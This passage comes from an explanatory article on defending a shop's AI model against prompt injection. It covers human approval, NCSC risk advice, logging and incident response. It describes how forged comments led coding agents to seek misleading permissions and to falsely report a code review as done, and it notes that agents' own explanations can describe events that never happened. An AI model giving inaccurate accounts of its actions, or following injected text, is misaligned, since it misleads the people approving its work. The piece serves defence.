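| CaMeL with policies | The same, and data going to the wrong reader | False content for a permitted reader, and a wrong branch |
| Context minimisation | The effect of a user's message on later steps | A harmful request in the first step |
| Rule of Two | Theft and serious actions by an unsupervised agent | False answers, spam, and harm that a person approves |

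The map-reduce design for supplier offers reduces the problem because each email can affect only its own line in the comparison. For an ordinary summary, the shop's best protection is probably for staff to open the original offers before they place a large order.

### When human approval helps

Approval works best when the person asked for the action and can see all of it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider a personal mail assistant that shows the user each message before sending it. Someone who has just asked for an email to a colleague will probably be willing to read the draft, and can spot a wrong recipient on a desktop screen. The check is much harder by voice on a watch or phone.

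One recommendation is not to exempt actions that look safe, such as sending email within the same company. An attacker might want the assistant to ask a colleague to ignore a security alert, and an internal email is ideal for that. Even a careful reader can miss data that an attacker has hidden in characters the screen doesn't display.

Some reviewers are careless, and people who approve requests all day stop reading them. If one employee had to approve every refund at the shop, up to 500 a day, they would have about a minute for each. Willison mentions that Troy Hunt, a security researcher, fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged. Tallam and Miller suggest reserving the strictest approval for actions that people can't undo or that outsiders can see, and letting harmless lookups run after a basic check. The shop could likewise require an employee's approval for large refunds but not for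 delivery questions.

Reading a permission request carefully doesn't help if the request misstates the fact that matters. In Choi and colleagues' study, three coding agents (Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI) asked for permission before running any command. The researchers made a stranger's comment look to the agent as if the project's maintainer had written it. The agent then asked to apply the maintainer's fix, and its explanation would have made sense if the maintainer had written the comment. In another test, the agents wrongly treated a code review as done and asked to merge the code. A developer who read the whole request would have had little reason to refuse.

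The Hacker News reports that when web agents asked for approval to click something on a page, the prompt didn't show what they would click or why. Adding an automated reviewer didn't help much either. It referred 14 of the 108 data injections to a person, but gave the right reason for only one. Its reasons for the other 13 would have led the person to look in the wrong place.

These were demonstrations, and no one has publicly reported a real attack that used the method. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the problem, but Choi told The Hacker News that his team knew of no released or planned fix.

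A developer could have caught the false review by reading the code without going through the agent, but that would lose much of the time the agent was supposed to save. The shop can get a similar check with less effort. Ordinary software, not the assistant, should fill in the approval screen from the order database, showing what the customer bought, what they paid, which card they used and how many refunds they have had. A forged claim in an email can't change those entries. The database won't show whether a parcel arrived, so the employee needs the courier's record for that.

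### Planning for the risk that remains

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to expect some injections to succeed. In a December 2025 post for the centre, David C argues that prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one database software has for SQL injection. He therefore advises risk owners to manage the remaining risk through design, operation and monitoring, and to be wary of any vendor that claims to "stop" prompt injection. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool for it.

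For the design itself, he puts more weight on safeguards that don't rely on a model than on keeping hostile text out. He also repeats a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model processing someone's text should have only that person's privileges. At the shop, an assistant reading a customer's email could then do what the customer could do on the shop's website, such as check their own orders, but it couldn't look up anyone else. This rule covers most of what the shop needs, and an owner can apply it without knowing about CaMeL.

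He advises recording enough to spot suspicious activity, possibly including everything the model reads and writes as well as its tool calls. Attackers usually have to refine their method, so a run of failed tool calls may be an early warning. Sixty failed lookups in one night would be worth investigating even if the assistant disclosed nothing.

### Responding when nobody knows the goal

If the shop finds an injected email or a night of unexplained lookups, it has to act before it knows what the attacker wanted, and it may never find out.

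It is safest to start by assuming that the attacker obtained everything the assistant could reach, because David C describes the impact as the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the tools. The shop should switch off the assistant's tools, then use evidence to narrow down what the attacker obtained. If a complete log records 300 lookups, the other 19,700 customers are probably safe, but any gaps in the log could hide further lookups.

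So the shop next needs to copy the tool calls, the sent mail, everything the model read and the original message with its hidden text, before anyone resets the assistant or deletes the email. The model's explanation of its actions is also worth keeping, but Choi and colleagues' tests show that it may describe events that never happened.

The shop should then revoke the assistant's passwords, access keys and login tokens and issue new ones with fewer permissions, because an attacker who has copied a key no longer needs the assistant. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential doesn't by itself establish which actions its user had authority to take. A refund logged under the shop's own credentials may therefore still be fraudulent.

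AgentCorruption showed that new credentials don't remove instructions the attacker has left behind. Staff should therefore search any order notes and settings the assistant could edit, and the shop's mailbox, where it could have emailed instructions to itself. If the assistant has long-term memory, restoring a copy of that memory from before the first suspicious message is safer than judging its entries one by one.

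Finally, the shop has to tell the people affected. Under UK data protection law, a business must report a personal data breach to the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk to people is high, the business must also tell them directly. Neither duty depends on knowing the attacker's goal. To make the warning useful, the shop would explain what the attacker may have seen and what a scam based on it might look like, such as a message that quotes a real order and asks for card details.

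All this may be far too much trouble if the attack was a prank. Getting the assistant to mention a flower in its reply does no damage, but a shop that writes to 20,000 customers about it will do itself some harm, because they may worry for nothing and then ignore a later warning that matters.

The shop can take some steps without taking them all, because their costs differ widely. Suppose that pausing the assistant for a day and replacing its credentials costs £300, and would prevent £100,000 of refund fraud if the attack were real. The precaution is worthwhile if the chance of that fraud is above 0.3%. Suppose also that writing to every customer costs £40,000, and would save customers £100,000 in scams after a real theft. The shop should then send the warning only if the chance of a theft is above 40%, unless the law requires it sooner. The amounts are invented, but the difference between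 the thresholds is realistic. Cheap, reversible steps make sense on slight suspicion, while a mass warning should usually wait a few hours for someone to read the log.

If the log showed no lookups and no mail to strangers, the shop's owner could probably rule out harm to customers from the flower email by lunchtime. Without a log, the owner would have to guess whether any of the 20,000 customers had been affected. If the shop had already limited the assistant to the sender's own record, the owner could ring that one customer.
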